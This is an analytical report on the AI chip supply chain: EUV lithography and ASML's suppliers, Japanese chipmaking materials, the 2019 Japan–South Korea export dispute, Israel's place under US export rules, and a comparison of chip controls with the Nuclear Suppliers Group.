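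Even a good mirror reflects only about 70 per cent of the light that reaches it. The light bounces off around eleven surfaces on its way to the wafer, including the photomask, which is itself a mirror. Only about 2 per cent of it (0.7 to the power of 11) arrives. This loss is the main reason the light source was so hard to develop. If the source is too dim, each exposure takes longer, and the scanner processes too few wafers to pay for itself.

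The last set of mirrors shrinks the pattern to a quarter of its size on the mask and focuses it on the wafer. The light covers only a narrow strip, so the mask and the wafer move in opposite directions to sweep it across the whole pattern. They have to stay aligned to within about a nanometre while accelerating rapidly. ASML's current standard machine processes 220 wafers an hour, or one every 16 seconds. It uses 50,000 droplets of tin a second, or about 800,000 for one layer on one wafer.

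ASML doesn't make most of the scanner's parts. According to ASML's *Strategic report* for 2025, about 80 per cent of the value of its materials comes from outside suppliers, and around 900 companies supply parts for its products. Two of the most important are German:

- **Carl Zeiss SMT** makes the mirrors, as well as the lenses for DUV scanners. It is ASML's only supplier of optics, and ASML says that without it the company "would effectively cease to be able to conduct our business".
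- **Trumpf** makes the powerful laser that hits the tin.

The light source comes from Cymer, a San Diego company that ASML bought in 2013. Dylan counts more than 450,000 components in each source and says that only Cymer and Trumpf together can build it. ASML designs the scanner, makes some of its modules, and gets all the parts to work together. Its factories are in the Netherlands, Germany, the United States, South Korea and Taiwan.

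Each of these parts would be hard to copy, and a rival would need to make them all work together. It would also need engineers with years of practice. Dylan gives the example of replacing the wiring around the light source's nozzle, which technicians have to learn by doing. ASML has about 10,000 customer-support staff, many of whom work inside customers' factories, so it learns from faults in machines in use.

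The market may also be too small for a second maker. Dylan estimates that ASML makes around 70 EUV machines a year for a handful of chipmakers, and that the technology cost tens of billions of dollars to develop. A newcomer would have to spend about as much before its first sale, then persuade a chipmaker to qualify an unproven machine. Meanwhile, ASML spent €4.7 billion on research in 2025. Its next generation of scanners raises the aperture from 0.33 to 0.55, which lowers the ratio of wavelength to aperture from 41 to about 25 and allows much finer lines. ASML expects chipmakers to start using them in high-volume production in 2027.

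Other methods could in principle replace EUV. Canon has worked for years on nanoimprint lithography, which presses a pattern into the resist with a stamp. But the stamp touches the wafer, so it wears out and picks up particles, and Canon has not yet solved these problems well enough for leading-edge processors. Electron beams can draw finer patterns than EUV light, but too slowly for mass production.

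### How ASML obtained the technology

Much of the early research on EUV took place in American government laboratories. ASML was then a fairly small company that Philips and ASM International had founded in 1984. Dutch government subsidies provided about half of its research budget in its first years.

In 1996 Congress cut the Department of Energy's funding for EUV research. Intel wanted the technology for its future chips, so it organised a consortium, EUV LLC, to pay the laboratories to continue. ASML and Zeiss started a European consortium, Euclides, in 1998, and the two consortia merged their efforts in 1999. Silicon Valley Group, the leading American lithography company, already belonged to EUV LLC, but Intel wanted more than one possible supplier. Nikon and Canon were the obvious candidates because both were then strong in lithography. According to Dylan, tensions between the United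 States and Japan ruled them out, and ASML got a licence to the American technology.

ASML bought SVG two years later, along with SVG's licence. By Dylan's account, ASML was then the only lithography company with access to the American patents. It still had to turn the research into a working product. It introduced its current series of EUV machines in 2013 and shipped the first one meant for high-volume production in 2018.

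ASML's monopoly is therefore due in good part to US government decisions. American officials kept the Japanese companies out and allowed a foreign company to buy the last important American competitor. They presumably did not expect only one company to succeed. If Nikon had received the same licence, there might be two suppliers today, though the cost of development could just as well have driven one of them out.

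This history also explains why ASML still has so much of its business in the United States. SVG's old site in Wilton, Connecticut, is ASML's largest research centre outside Europe, and ASML's electron-beam inspection business developed in San Jose. Dylan adds that ASML still builds its EUV machines under the Department of Energy's licence. The licence may matter less now, since American patents generally last 20 years and those from the 1990s have probably expired. The US government's current influence more likely comes from the parts ASML makes in San Diego and Wilton, because ASML could not quickly move that production elsewhere.

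### Materials from Japan

Materials receive less attention than scanners because they cost far less, but a factory stops without them. Japanese companies have strong positions in at least four:

- **Photoresist.** JSR, Tokyo Ohka Kogyo, Shin-Etsu Chemical and Fujifilm supply most advanced resist, and by common estimates Japanese companies have around 90 per cent of the market for EUV resist. An EUV scanner delivers relatively few particles of light to each spot, so the resist has to react to very few of them and still leave a clean edge.
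- **Silicon wafers.** Shin-Etsu and Sumco together make roughly half of the world's large wafers. Taiwan's GlobalWafers, Germany's Siltronic and South Korea's SK Siltron make most of the rest.
- **Mask blanks.** These are the plates from which manufacturers make photomasks. Two Japanese companies, Hoya and AGC, dominate the market for EUV blanks, which need a nearly perfect mirror coating. For finished advanced photomasks, Lin gives Japan 53 per cent, the United States 40 and Taiwan 7.
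- **Packaging film.** Ajinomoto, a food company best known for its seasoning, makes nearly all of the insulating film that separates the layers of wiring in the base of a processor package.

These four differ in how easily a buyer could replace them. A factory that lost its Japanese wafers could look for more from Taiwan, Germany or South Korea, although companies there could not double their output quickly. EUV resist and mask blanks have far fewer alternatives. Lam Research sells a dry-film resist that would give factories an American source, but a manufacturer has to adjust its process to use it. Few customers have wanted to replace Ajinomoto's film, although another chemical company could probably copy it. The film is a tiny part of the cost of a package that may hold thousands of dollars' worth of chips, so switching to an unproven film would risk those chips to save a little money.

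Refusing to sell materials disrupts existing production sooner than refusing to sell machines. Scanners last for decades, and ASML says about 95 per cent of the machines it has sold in the last 30 years are still in use. A buyer that cannot get new scanners has less room to expand, but it can usually keep running the ones it has, as long as it can get repairs and parts. Resist is used up in production and has to be replaced. Many kinds keep for less than a year, so a buyer cannot build up several years' stock, and production would begin to suffer within months if supplies stopped completely.

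### Why no country can equip a factory alone

None of the supplying countries makes everything a leading-edge factory needs. The United States comes closest, with strong companies in deposition, etching and inspection, but on its own it would lack scanners, advanced tracks and EUV mask blanks. Japan could supply the tracks, immersion scanners from Nikon, much of the etching equipment and most of the materials, but it would still need EUV machines from ASML and many deposition and inspection tools from American companies. The Netherlands makes scanners and equipment for atomic layer deposition and hybrid bonding, but few of the other machines. Taiwan and South Korea are excellent at running the factories but import most of the equipment.

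Japan has relied on foreign technology in its own attempt to return to leading-edge chip production. The government has given very large subsidies to Rapidus, a company founded in 2022 to make 2-nanometre chips. Rapidus got its basic process from IBM in the United States and its EUV scanners from ASML.

The companies also depend on one another's parts. An American tool may contain Japanese valves or ceramics, and ASML's EUV scanners need German mirrors and an American light source. A government that cut off a partner might soon leave its own companies unable to finish their products. Dylan argues that if the Netherlands stopped delivering EUV scanners to put pressure on the United States, the result would be "mutually assured destruction at best", because the United States could withhold the American parts. That is plausible for a long dispute, but in a short one the two sides might not suffer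 equally, since ASML could use its stock of parts for a while and American factories could keep using the scanners they already have.

The supplying countries can still act together against a buyer outside the group, but this dependence makes it risky for them to use chokepoints against each other. Governments have rarely tried to do so, and the clearest case is from 2019.

### Japan's restrictions on South Korea in 2019

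On 1 July 2019 Japan announced stricter licensing for exports to South Korea of three materials that South Korean electronics companies used. The rules took effect three days later and covered photoresist for EUV lithography, high-purity hydrogen fluoride for etching and cleaning, and fluorinated polyimide, a plastic film mainly for displays. Exporters had been able to use a general licence that covered many shipments over several years. Under the new rules they needed approval for each contract, which could take around 90 days. In August Japan also removed South Korea from its list of trusted trading partners.

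Japan's government cited weaknesses in South Korea's export controls as the reason. South Korea regarded the measures as retaliation for an October 2018 ruling by its Supreme Court that ordered a Japanese steel company to compensate Koreans for forced labour during the colonial period. The timing makes the Korean explanation more convincing, although Japan never accepted it.

Japan appeared to have a great deal of leverage. In the first five months of 2019, it supplied more than 90 per cent of South Korea's imports of photoresist and fluorinated polyimide, and about 44 per cent of its imports of hydrogen fluoride. Samsung and SK Hynix had limited stocks, and Samsung's leader flew to Japan within days to look for supplies.

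However, neither company had to stop production, mainly because Japan had not banned the exports. It approved a first shipment of EUV resist in early August and more licences followed, so the restrictions caused delays and uncertainty but never cut off supply completely. Samsung also reportedly bought resist from a Belgian plant that JSR, a Japanese company, ran with the research institute imec. The plant could sell without a Japanese licence because Japan's licensing rules applied to shipments from Japan. The legal test for a chokepoint mattered here because Japanese companies controlled most of the world's supply, but Japan's government did not control all of their factories.

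South Korea then spent heavily on alternatives. The government chose 100 important materials, parts and machines that it wanted new suppliers for, and offered subsidies and faster permits. The Korean company Soulbrain expanded its production of high-purity hydrogen fluoride, and SK Materials began making the gas form. By 2020 the value of South Korea's hydrogen fluoride imports from Japan had fallen more than 80 per cent from its 2018 level. The Japanese producers Stella Chemifa and Morita Chemical lost a large part of their sales in Korea, and some of that business did not come back when the dispute ended.

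Photoresist was much harder to replace. The American company DuPont agreed in January 2020 to develop and make EUV resist in South Korea, and Korean companies started their own projects. Even so, Japan still supplied roughly three-quarters of South Korea's photoresist imports in 2022.

Japan did not get a quick political concession either. South Korea complained to the World Trade Organization, took Japan off its own list of trusted partners and threatened to end an agreement on sharing military intelligence, while Korean consumers boycotted Japanese goods. The dispute lasted until March 2023, when a new South Korean government offered to compensate the victims through a Korean foundation. Japan then lifted the restrictions on the three materials, and South Korea dropped its complaint. The restrictions may have contributed to the settlement, but the new president wanted better relations with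 Japan anyway, and both governments were worried about North Korea and China.

The case is only a partial test because Japan never used its full leverage. A complete ban on EUV resist could have seriously damaged Samsung within months, and it would also have hurt the Japanese companies that sold to Samsung or bought its memory. The dispute does show that the effect of a restriction depends on the item. Within about a year and a half, Japan lost most of its Korean market for hydrogen fluoride over a threat of delay, because another experienced chemical company could learn to purify it. Japan lost much less of the photoresist market. South Korea could also buy from Belgium and bring in DuPont, whereas a country facing restrictions from all the main suppliers at once would have to develop more of the substitutes itself.

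## What does Israel supply, and how do American rules treat it?

Israel supplies machines that measure and inspect wafers, designs for NVIDIA's networking chips, and less advanced chips from Intel and Tower Semiconductor factories. It doesn't make AI processors, high-bandwidth memory or lithography scanners. American companies own most of the largest sites. Israel is a close ally of the United States, but it doesn't belong to the main export control groups, and American chip rules have several times treated it less favourably than Japan or the Netherlands.

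### What a metrology tool measures

Nova, based in Rehovot, makes tools that measure features too small for an ordinary microscope. Its optical tools shine light of many wavelengths onto a repeating pattern on the wafer and record how much of each wavelength comes back. Software then calculates the reflection expected from lines of a certain width, height and slope, and adjusts these numbers until the calculation matches the measurement. This is quick and doesn't damage the wafer, but it needs a good model, because two different shapes can reflect light in nearly the same way. Nova also sells X-ray tools, which knock electrons out of a film and measure their energy. The energy depends on the element, so engineers can work out what the film contains and how thick it is.

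Camtek, in Migdal HaEmek, makes machines that inspect larger features at later stages of production. Dies in a package usually connect through tiny metal bumps, and a bump that is a few micrometres too short may not touch the die above it. The machines check for cracks, scratches and missing bumps, and measure bump height. Camtek says in its annual report for 2022 that the aim is to ensure that only "known good dies" reach customers.

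Advanced packaging makes this work more valuable. A Rubin package holds 96 memory dies, in eight stacks of twelve. If one die in a hundred were faulty and nobody noticed before stacking, only about 38 per cent of packages would have fully working memory (0.99 to the power of 96). If one in a thousand were faulty, 91 per cent would. Packaging also adds more to measure, including the thickness of each ground-down wafer, the vertical connections through it and the alignment of the dies. A wafer factory can often measure a few sample points on each wafer, but a packaging plant may need to check every bump.

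Camtek's sales have grown with this demand. Its revenue was $112.3 million in the third quarter of 2024, 40 per cent more than a year earlier, and it expected about $427 million for the whole year, according to TechTime's *Camtek to Acquire Tel Aviv-Based Visual Layer*. AI probably doesn't account for all the growth, since Camtek also sells to makers of image sensors and silicon carbide chips, as SEMI's *Camtek Ltd* notes.

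### Who owns the plants, and who could replace them

| Company and main Israeli sites | Headquarters | What the sites supply | Main alternatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nova, Rehovot | Israel | Optical and X-ray metrology | KLA and Onto Innovation (United States) |
| Camtek, Migdal HaEmek | Israel | Inspection and bump measurement for packaging | Onto Innovation and KLA (United States) |
| Applied Materials, Rehovot | United States | Electron-beam metrology, wafer inspection | Hitachi High-Tech (Japan), KLA (United States) |
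| KLA, Migdal HaEmek and Yavne | United States | Tools that check whether layers line up; circuit-board inspection | ASML (Netherlands) for layer alignment |
| NVIDIA, Yokneam | United States | Design of networking chips and switches | Broadcom (United States) |
| Intel, Kiryat Gat | United States | Processors for servers and PCs | AMD's processors, made by TSMC |
| Tower Semiconductor, Migdal HaEmek | Israel | Analogue and optical chips on older processes | GlobalFoundries (United States), TSMC (Taiwan) |

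No Israeli-owned company in the table has a position like ASML's. Nova and Camtek both have American competitors, and KLA is much bigger than either, with revenue of about $12 billion in the year to June 2025. Intel named both Nova and Camtek among its top suppliers for 2026, according to TechTime's *Three Israeli Companies Named Among Intel's Top Global Suppliers for 2026*. The award is good evidence that Intel values their tools, but not that it would struggle to replace them. Replacing them would still take time, more likely a year or two than a decade, because a factory compares new measurements with years of old ones from the same type of tool and would have to requalify its process.

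The American substitutes for Israeli equipment also depend partly on work done in Israel. Applied Materials bought two Israeli companies, Opal and Orbot Instruments, in the 1990s and still develops much of its metrology and inspection equipment in Rehovot, the same city as Nova. KLA's main Israeli site is in the same small town as Camtek. If Israeli companies refused to sell, buyers would still have good American alternatives, but a war that stopped work across Israel could interrupt the supply of some of those too. In June 2025 an Iranian missile hit the Weizmann Institute, which is also in Rehovot.

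NVIDIA's Israeli business is probably the country's most important supplier to AI data centres. NVIDIA bought Mellanox, an Israeli maker of fast networking equipment, for about $7 billion in 2020. NVIDIA's networking revenue reached about $13 billion in the financial year to January 2025. Engineers in Yokneam and elsewhere in Israel design adapters and switches that let thousands of GPUs work on one model. Outside manufacturers make the chips, so Israel has no large production line that a government could stop. Israel contributes several thousand experienced engineers, whom NVIDIA could not quickly replace. Washington already has authority over NVIDIA, their employer.

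Intel's factory at Kiryat Gat makes advanced chips, but with immersion DUV lithography rather than EUV. Intel planned a $25 billion expansion of the site but halted the work in 2024. Intel's server processors can manage data in a rack of GPUs, but AMD and others sell good substitutes.

Tower manufactures chips for other companies on older processes. Some of these chips turn electrical signals into light for the optical links in data centres, which gives Tower a small part in the AI boom. It buys chipmaking equipment rather than selling it, and it has Chinese customers but no factories in China, according to an interviewee in Globes' *Chip equipment cos Nova, Camtek slip from peak* (2024). Intel agreed to buy Tower for $5.4 billion in 2022 but dropped the deal in August 2023 because Chinese regulators had not approved it. Both companies did business in China, so the Chinese government could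 in effect block a merger between an American company and an Israeli one.

### Israel's place in the export control system

Israel is not a member of the Wassenaar Arrangement or the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG), but it voluntarily follows many of their rules. Its civilian export order uses Wassenaar's list of dual-use goods, and it has said that it will act in line with the NSG's guidelines. Wassenaar admits new members by consensus, and Israel's absence from the Non-Proliferation Treaty counts against it, although India joined Wassenaar in 2017 without signing the treaty. The NSG's guidelines also restrict sales to Israel itself, because they generally rule out selling reactors or nuclear fuel to countries that don't accept international inspection of all their nuclear facilities.

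Israel's non-membership in Wassenaar matters in American law because BIS bases its export rules on country groups. Group A:1 largely follows Wassenaar membership, and A:5 contains the closest export control partners. Israel is in A:6, a second tier of partners, rather than in either of those groups. It is also in D:4, which BIS uses for concerns about missile technology. Exports of AI chips to D:4 countries normally need a licence, but when BIS revised the rules in December 2024, they exempted D:4 countries that were also in A:6. At that point, Israeli buyers could generally import NVIDIA's GPUs without a licence.

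Israel's Defence Ministry licenses exports of military goods and of dual-use goods for military users, while the Economy Ministry licenses dual-use exports to civilian users. A Chinese chip factory would usually count as civilian. The Wassenaar list covers relatively few inspection tools, so many Israeli machines for such a factory probably don't need an Israeli licence.

The Economy Ministry published a draft law on civilian exports in April 2026. Herzog Fox & Neeman's *Publication of Draft Bill* (2026) explains that the existing system lacks primary legislation, meaning a law passed by parliament. The bill would give officials three powers that matter for chips:

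- They could impose end-use controls on unlisted items.
- They could control technical assistance and the transfer of knowledge to civilian users, which might include some servicing of machines abroad.
- They could fine companies and hold their managers personally liable.

The bill would also give the Economy Ministry more influence over civilian licences, and the defence and foreign ministries less. The Economy Ministry might be less willing to refuse a profitable sale, so broader powers would not necessarily lead to stricter decisions. The government presented the bill as a way to fill gaps in Israeli law and match other countries' systems, and there is no clear evidence that it was mainly a response to American pressure over chips.

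Israel took part in the December 2025 launch of Pax Silica, an American initiative on technology supply chains, but did not sign the founding declaration that day, according to Heidlage and Kolluru's *US Inaugurates Pax Silica With Seven Allies*.

### The December 2024 equipment rule

In December 2024 the United States extended its license requirements to more foreign-made chipmaking equipment. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2024) exempted 33 countries from much of the rule, including Japan, the Netherlands and Iceland, but not Israel. The bureau said the exempt governments belong to groups such as the Wassenaar Arrangement and have the legal authority to control the most important equipment.

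This can't be the whole explanation, since South Korea is a Wassenaar member and isn't on the list either. But the rules are stricter for Israel than for South Korea, because South Korea is in Country Group A:5. For sales to certain companies on the Entity List, an Israeli toolmaker exporting from Israel needs an American licence for a wide range of equipment, including ordinary inspection machines. A South Korean company exporting from South Korea needs one for only a single category, and only if its own government lacks equivalent controls.

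The rule also allows an exemption from its countrywide licensing for the most sensitive equipment. A company in an unlisted country is exempt if that country's government has put the same items on its own control list and judges license applications by the same policy. Israel could therefore spare its companies some American licensing, but only by refusing roughly the same sales itself. Nova and Camtek might not welcome that, because China is a large market for them.

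Some Israeli companies had already asked the US Commerce Department to exempt them from an earlier round of controls, according to Globes' *US-China chip war causing collateral damage in Israel*. They have good reason to take the American claims seriously. INSS, an Israeli security institute, describes in *Tightened Global Enforcement of US Export Controls* how BIS fined the disk-drive company Seagate for selling Huawei 7.4 million drives made outside the United States. The fine was more than twice Seagate's net profit on the sales.

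### The January 2025 framework

A month later the Biden administration proposed worldwide licensing for AI chips. The proposal exempted 18 partners, including Taiwan and South Korea but not Israel, from most of the restrictions. Israeli buyers would have needed American permission to import advanced GPUs, including ones that NVIDIA had partly designed in Israel. Countries in Israel's position would have faced a limit of about 50,000 advanced GPUs over three years, according to a Bloomberg figure cited in Globes' *Biden includes Israel in graphics processor export restrictions*.

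The American government wanted a worldwide system to stop chips from reaching China and Russia through third countries, even friendly ones. That goal doesn't explain why it trusted Ireland more than Israel. Israel's weaker standing in the export control groups may have been one reason. Globes called the decision a severe blow and suggested that Israel lobby the incoming Trump administration.

Israel never had to win its own exemption because BIS dropped the framework. After protests from industry and America's partners, BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the framework, and it formally rescinded the rules in November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

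### Israeli chip designers after November 2026

The same November rule created a new problem for Israeli companies that design chips and have them made abroad. Since January 2025, foundries have had to presume that a logic chip made at 16 nanometres or below is a restricted AI chip unless they can show otherwise. One way to rebut the presumption is for the designer to attest that the chip is below the performance limits. BIS accepts this attestation only from "approved" designers, which it has vetted individually, and "authorized" ones, which qualify mainly by where they are headquartered.

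Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) warns that designers headquartered in Israel cannot be "authorized" and will face immediate disruption unless BIS has already approved them. According to the law firm WSGR, the January 2025 rule already had the same condition, requiring an authorized designer to have its headquarters in Taiwan or in a country in group A:1 or A:5. BIS made an exception by name for Taiwan, which is not a Wassenaar member, but not for Israel.

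Before the November change, a foundry could clear a chip from any designer if it packaged the chip itself outside China and the other restricted countries and then verified the number of transistors, as Mondaq's *BIS Issues Export Control Compliance Requirements for Semiconductor Fabricators* explains. The new rule closes such routes to unapproved designers in country groups D:1, D:4 and D:5. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) gives the reason as "critical oversight" of companies in certain countries that use advanced factories elsewhere. Its summary doesn't mention Israel, and describes the affected places as those that need a licence for AI chips. Israel is in D:4 but has been exempt from that licence through group A:6, so its inclusion may be partly a side effect of the country groups. Companies would be safer planning around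 Holland & Knight's reading.

The rule could affect chips that have little to do with large AI models. Hailo, a Tel Aviv company, designs small AI processors for cameras and cars, and a foundry that makes such a chip at 16 nanometres has to apply the presumption to it. According to The Vanguard USA's *TSMC Reportedly Holds Shipments Under New BIS Chip Rule* (2026), TSMC paused shipments for several Chinese and non-Chinese designers within days. The article relays a Nikkei Asia report that TSMC has not confirmed, and it names no Israeli company.

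American companies' design centres in Israel should have much less trouble, since BIS has approved NVIDIA and Intel. Israeli-owned designers can apply for approval too, or comment on the rule until 19 January 2027. A start-up that can't wait could move its headquarters to an eligible country and keep its engineers in Israel.

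## Why does chip supply give a different pattern of control from nuclear supply?

The parts of an AI chip that are hardest to make come from one to three firms each, nearly all in countries allied with the United States, so one government can sometimes stop a buyer by blocking sales. Many more firms make the goods that a nuclear weapons programme needs, so governments rely on a supplier group, a treaty and international inspectors to limit nuclear sales. AI chips have no equivalent of any of these. The main nuclear supplier group also includes Russia and China, whereas the chip controls are aimed at China.

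### How the Nuclear Suppliers Group works

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which took effect in 1970, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to make any and let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check that they are not diverting nuclear material to weapons. These checks are called safeguards. The treaty also forbids members to sell nuclear material or specialised nuclear equipment to a country without nuclear weapons unless safeguards cover the sale. In 1971 some of the main exporters formed the Zangger Committee to agree on which equipment this rule covered.

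India, which had not signed the treaty, exploded a nuclear device in May 1974 using plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The following year Canada, France, Japan, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom, the United States and West Germany began meeting in London to agree on stricter conditions for nuclear sales. Meeting outside the treaty let them include France, which didn't join it until 1992. This "London Club" became the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG). The group's official history, which appears in the IAEA's *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of the Argentine Republic* (2026), refers only to a test by "a non-nuclear-weapon State", without naming India.

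The group has two sets of guidelines:

- **Part 1**, from 1978, covers goods made specially for nuclear use, such as reactors, fuel and enrichment plants. Members call the list of these goods the trigger list, because selling anything on it triggers a requirement for IAEA safeguards in the buyer's country. The buyer's government must give formal assurances, and it needs the seller's consent before it passes the most sensitive items on to anyone else.
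- **Part 2**, from 1992, covers dual-use goods that could make a major contribution to a weapons programme. The first version had 67 categories, according to NTI's *Nuclear Suppliers Group*, a profile by the Nuclear Threat Initiative.

Members added Part 2 because of Iraq, which had signed the NPT and accepted inspections. Before 1991, governments paid little attention to dual-use goods, according to the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory's *The Power of Integrators, Financiers, and Insurers to Reduce Proliferation Risks*. They then discovered that Iraq had used imported dual-use goods to develop a fairly sophisticated weapons programme.

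At the 1992 meeting, members also agreed to sell trigger-list goods only to countries that accept safeguards on all their nuclear activities, present and future, although the five nuclear powers that the NPT recognises are exempt. Under a narrower rule, a country could open the reactor it had bought to inspectors and build a bomb somewhere else. Members also agreed to tell each other when they refuse to license a dual-use export, and not to approve the same sale without first consulting the government that refused. In 2004 they added a "catch-all" control for unlisted goods that may be going to a nuclear weapons programme, much like the American end-use controls on goods for Chinese chip factories.

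The guidelines are not legally binding, and the group has no secretariat or general budget and cannot punish members that ignore them. The group also decides by consensus, which slows it down. Members spent years arguing over stricter rules for selling enrichment technology, which concentrates the type of uranium that a bomb needs, and reprocessing technology, which extracts plutonium from used fuel. According to NTI, Brazil and Argentina objected to a condition that buyers accept wider inspections, and Turkey feared that suppliers would treat the whole Middle East as too dangerous to sell to. In 2009 the G8 countries said they would start applying a draft of the rules nationally, and the full group agreed on a version in 2011.

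The Nuclear Suppliers Group has grown from seven governments to 48. Russia took over the Soviet Union's place, and China joined in 2004. The United States and the Soviet Union could work together on nuclear supply even during the Cold War because neither wanted more countries to have nuclear weapons. Members don't always trust each other, though. In August 2023 the US Commerce Department began requiring licences for more nuclear-related exports to China because it feared diversion to military use (Mince, Schroll and Frederic, 2023, *New Nuclear Nonproliferation Controls on China and Macau*).

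### The exception for India

India has nuclear weapons and doesn't accept safeguards on all its nuclear activities. The 1992 rule would therefore bar it from buying a reactor from any NSG member, but it has been able to buy from all of them since September 2008.

In July 2005 the United States and India announced plans for civil nuclear cooperation, which required an exception from the Nuclear Suppliers Group's rules. India agreed to separate its civilian nuclear facilities from its military ones, open the civilian ones to the IAEA and continue its moratorium on nuclear testing. Several members had concerns, especially Austria, Ireland and New Zealand, and any of them could have blocked the exception. On 5 September 2008 India's foreign minister restated the moratorium and the country's policy of not using nuclear weapons first. The next day the group accepted the American proposal with minor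 changes. The exception lets members sell to India's safeguarded civilian facilities, even though India's military programme remains closed to inspectors.

The American motive was largely political. Washington wanted closer relations with India, partly as a counterweight to China. Other members could expect to sell reactors and fuel. When American officials briefed the group on the deal in November 2007, France and Russia declined to say much about their own plans for cooperation with India. France signed a nuclear agreement with India by the end of September 2008, before the US Congress had finished approving the American one. The commercial gains were smaller than many expected. Russia has built reactors in India, but fifteen years later American and French companies had built none, partly because a 2010 Indian law exposed suppliers to claims after an accident.

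Critics argued that imported fuel would let India save its own uranium for weapons. The exception also made it harder to object to other awkward sales. China has continued to supply reactors to Pakistan, which, like India, has nuclear weapons and has not signed the NPT. China justified some of these sales by pointing to contracts from before it joined the group. The United States objected to a sale of two more reactors in 2013, but the group had no way to stop the sale.

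India has since tried to join the NSG, but China has blocked its application since 2016, saying India must first sign the NPT. Hiroshima for Peace reports that China also wants the group to admit Pakistan if it admits India. Three small countries gave way under American pressure in 2008, while China has held out over India's membership, so consensus seems to protect a rule only when a member is willing to accept the consequences of objecting. A supplier group for chips would probably also be asked for exceptions by countries that its most powerful members want as partners.

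### How many suppliers have to refuse

Belfield (2024) argues in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that the supply chain for AI chips is easier to monitor and secure than the one for nuclear material. He writes that each dual-use item on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three companies.

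The nuclear half of this comparison is hard to check because Belfield attributes it to "Doyle 2019" but lists no work by Doyle in his references. Readers can't tell from his paper what Doyle counted, such as whether two subsidiaries of one company count once or twice. The range is plausible, but there is little other evidence. Viski and Stewart (2018), in *The Changing Architecture of Nuclear Trade*, wrote that no comprehensive study had established how widely these goods are made. They examined 26 sensitive technologies to help fill the gap, but their published abstract gives no counts.

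For the chip side of his comparison, Belfield relies on *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which he co-wrote. It says several critical steps have fewer than three suppliers. That is true of EUV scanners and nearly true of leading-edge foundries.

The comparison is still somewhat unfair, because it sets ordinary industrial goods on the nuclear side against the most specialised steps on the chip side. An enrichment plant, which only a handful of organisations in the world can supply, is a closer match for an EUV scanner. The chip supply chain also has common goods, such as wafer handlers. But Belfield has a point, because Iraq showed that a country can make a lot of progress on a nuclear programme by assembling dual-use goods that many firms sell, and nobody has yet made similar progress towards an EUV scanner that way.

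Suppose a buyer can use any of *n* interchangeable suppliers, and each refuses independently with probability *p*. The buyer gets nothing only if all of them refuse, which has probability *p*ⁿ.

| Suppliers | Chance of denial if each refuses 95% of the time | Chance of denial if each refuses 99% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| 3 | 0.86 | 0.97 |
| 6 | 0.74 | 0.94 |
| 59 | 0.05 | 0.55 |

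A buyer with 59 possible suppliers can almost always find one willing to sell, even if each refuses 95 per cent of the time. If each refuses 99 per cent of the time, the buyer still succeeds nearly half the time.

However, if a buyer needs several items that each have only one supplier, one refusal is enough to stop it. If a factory needs three such items and each supplier refuses half the time, the chance of at least one refusal is 0.875 (1 − 0.5³). If each refuses 95 per cent of the time, the chance is above 0.999. A leading-edge chip factory is in roughly this position because it needs Dutch scanners, Japanese tracks and several kinds of American equipment, whereas a buyer of finished AI chips needs only one seller.

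These numbers are illustrative. Governments rather than firms usually decide on exports, so the number of governments matters more than the number of manufacturers. If the 59 manufacturers were in 12 countries and each government refused 95 per cent of the time, the chance of denial would be 0.54 instead of 0.05. Counting governments also makes AI memory look more concentrated. *Artificial Intelligence* gives high-bandwidth memory a concentration score of 4,174, equivalent to about 2.4 firms of equal size (10,000 divided by 4,174). Design software, with a score of 2,030, has the equivalent of nearly five. But two governments, in Seoul and Washington, have authority over all three leading memory makers.

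In practice, refusals also aren't independent. The NSG's consultation rule exists to make members refuse together. Suppose the 59 suppliers followed a joint decision 80 per cent of the time, refusing 95 per cent of such requests, and decided separately the rest of the time. The chance of denial would rise from 0.05 to about 0.77. With a single supplier, coordination makes no difference. This is probably the main reason why nuclear exporters needed a large supplier group and why the United States could do so much to restrict the supply of EUV scanners by persuading one government. Deposition and etching equipment is more like the nuclear case, because American, Japanese and Dutch companies can all make at least some of it.

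One supplier's refusal can also encourage another to sell. When five suppliers turn a buyer down, the sixth can charge more. Political rivalry can also encourage sales. The political scientist Matthew Kroenig, in a talk summarised by the Carnegie Endowment (2010), argued that governments have given sensitive nuclear help to countries that shared their enemies. The Soviet Union gave China designs and key parts for enrichment and reprocessing plants between 1958 and 1960 to limit American influence in Asia. France helped Israel build its reprocessing plant at Dimona because it worried about Egypt's involvement in Algeria. An American refusal could have given suppliers like these a reason to sell.

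Having only one supplier carries its own risk. If the Dutch government changed its policy on EUV scanners, no other government could make up for it. The control therefore depends on the Dutch government's willingness to continue it, and that government knows its own company bears nearly all the lost sales.

### China as both target and supplier

Nuclear export controls have mostly targeted countries that were not important suppliers, such as Iraq, Iran, Libya and North Korea. The largest exporters could agree to restrict exports to them without giving up much trade. The Nuclear Suppliers Group's conditions also apply to its own members, most of which import nuclear goods and have to give the same assurances as other importers.

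A country can usually satisfy those conditions. The group describes cooperation as the principle and restrictions as the exception, and says that almost all refusals have concerned countries with nuclear programmes outside IAEA safeguards. That account is no doubt flattering, but countries do have an incentive to accept inspections, because those that open their facilities to inspectors can normally buy reactors.

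The chip controls offer China no such bargain, and no inspection would entitle a Chinese company to an EUV scanner. According to *The Desirability and Feasibility of Strategic Trade Controls* (2023), from CISSM, a research centre at the University of Maryland, American controls used to focus on weapons of mass destruction, but the Biden administration's security strategy treated competition with China as the main concern. Belfield proposes a Secure Chips Agreement that would let countries buy advanced chips if they met certain safety conditions, partly because the existing controls offer them no similar way to qualify.

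China is a large customer for older chips and equipment, a growing manufacturer of both, and an important source of materials, so it can retaliate in ways that Iraq could not. A chip supplier group also could not easily admit every important supplier, as the Nuclear Suppliers Group has, because China would then have a veto over controls on itself.

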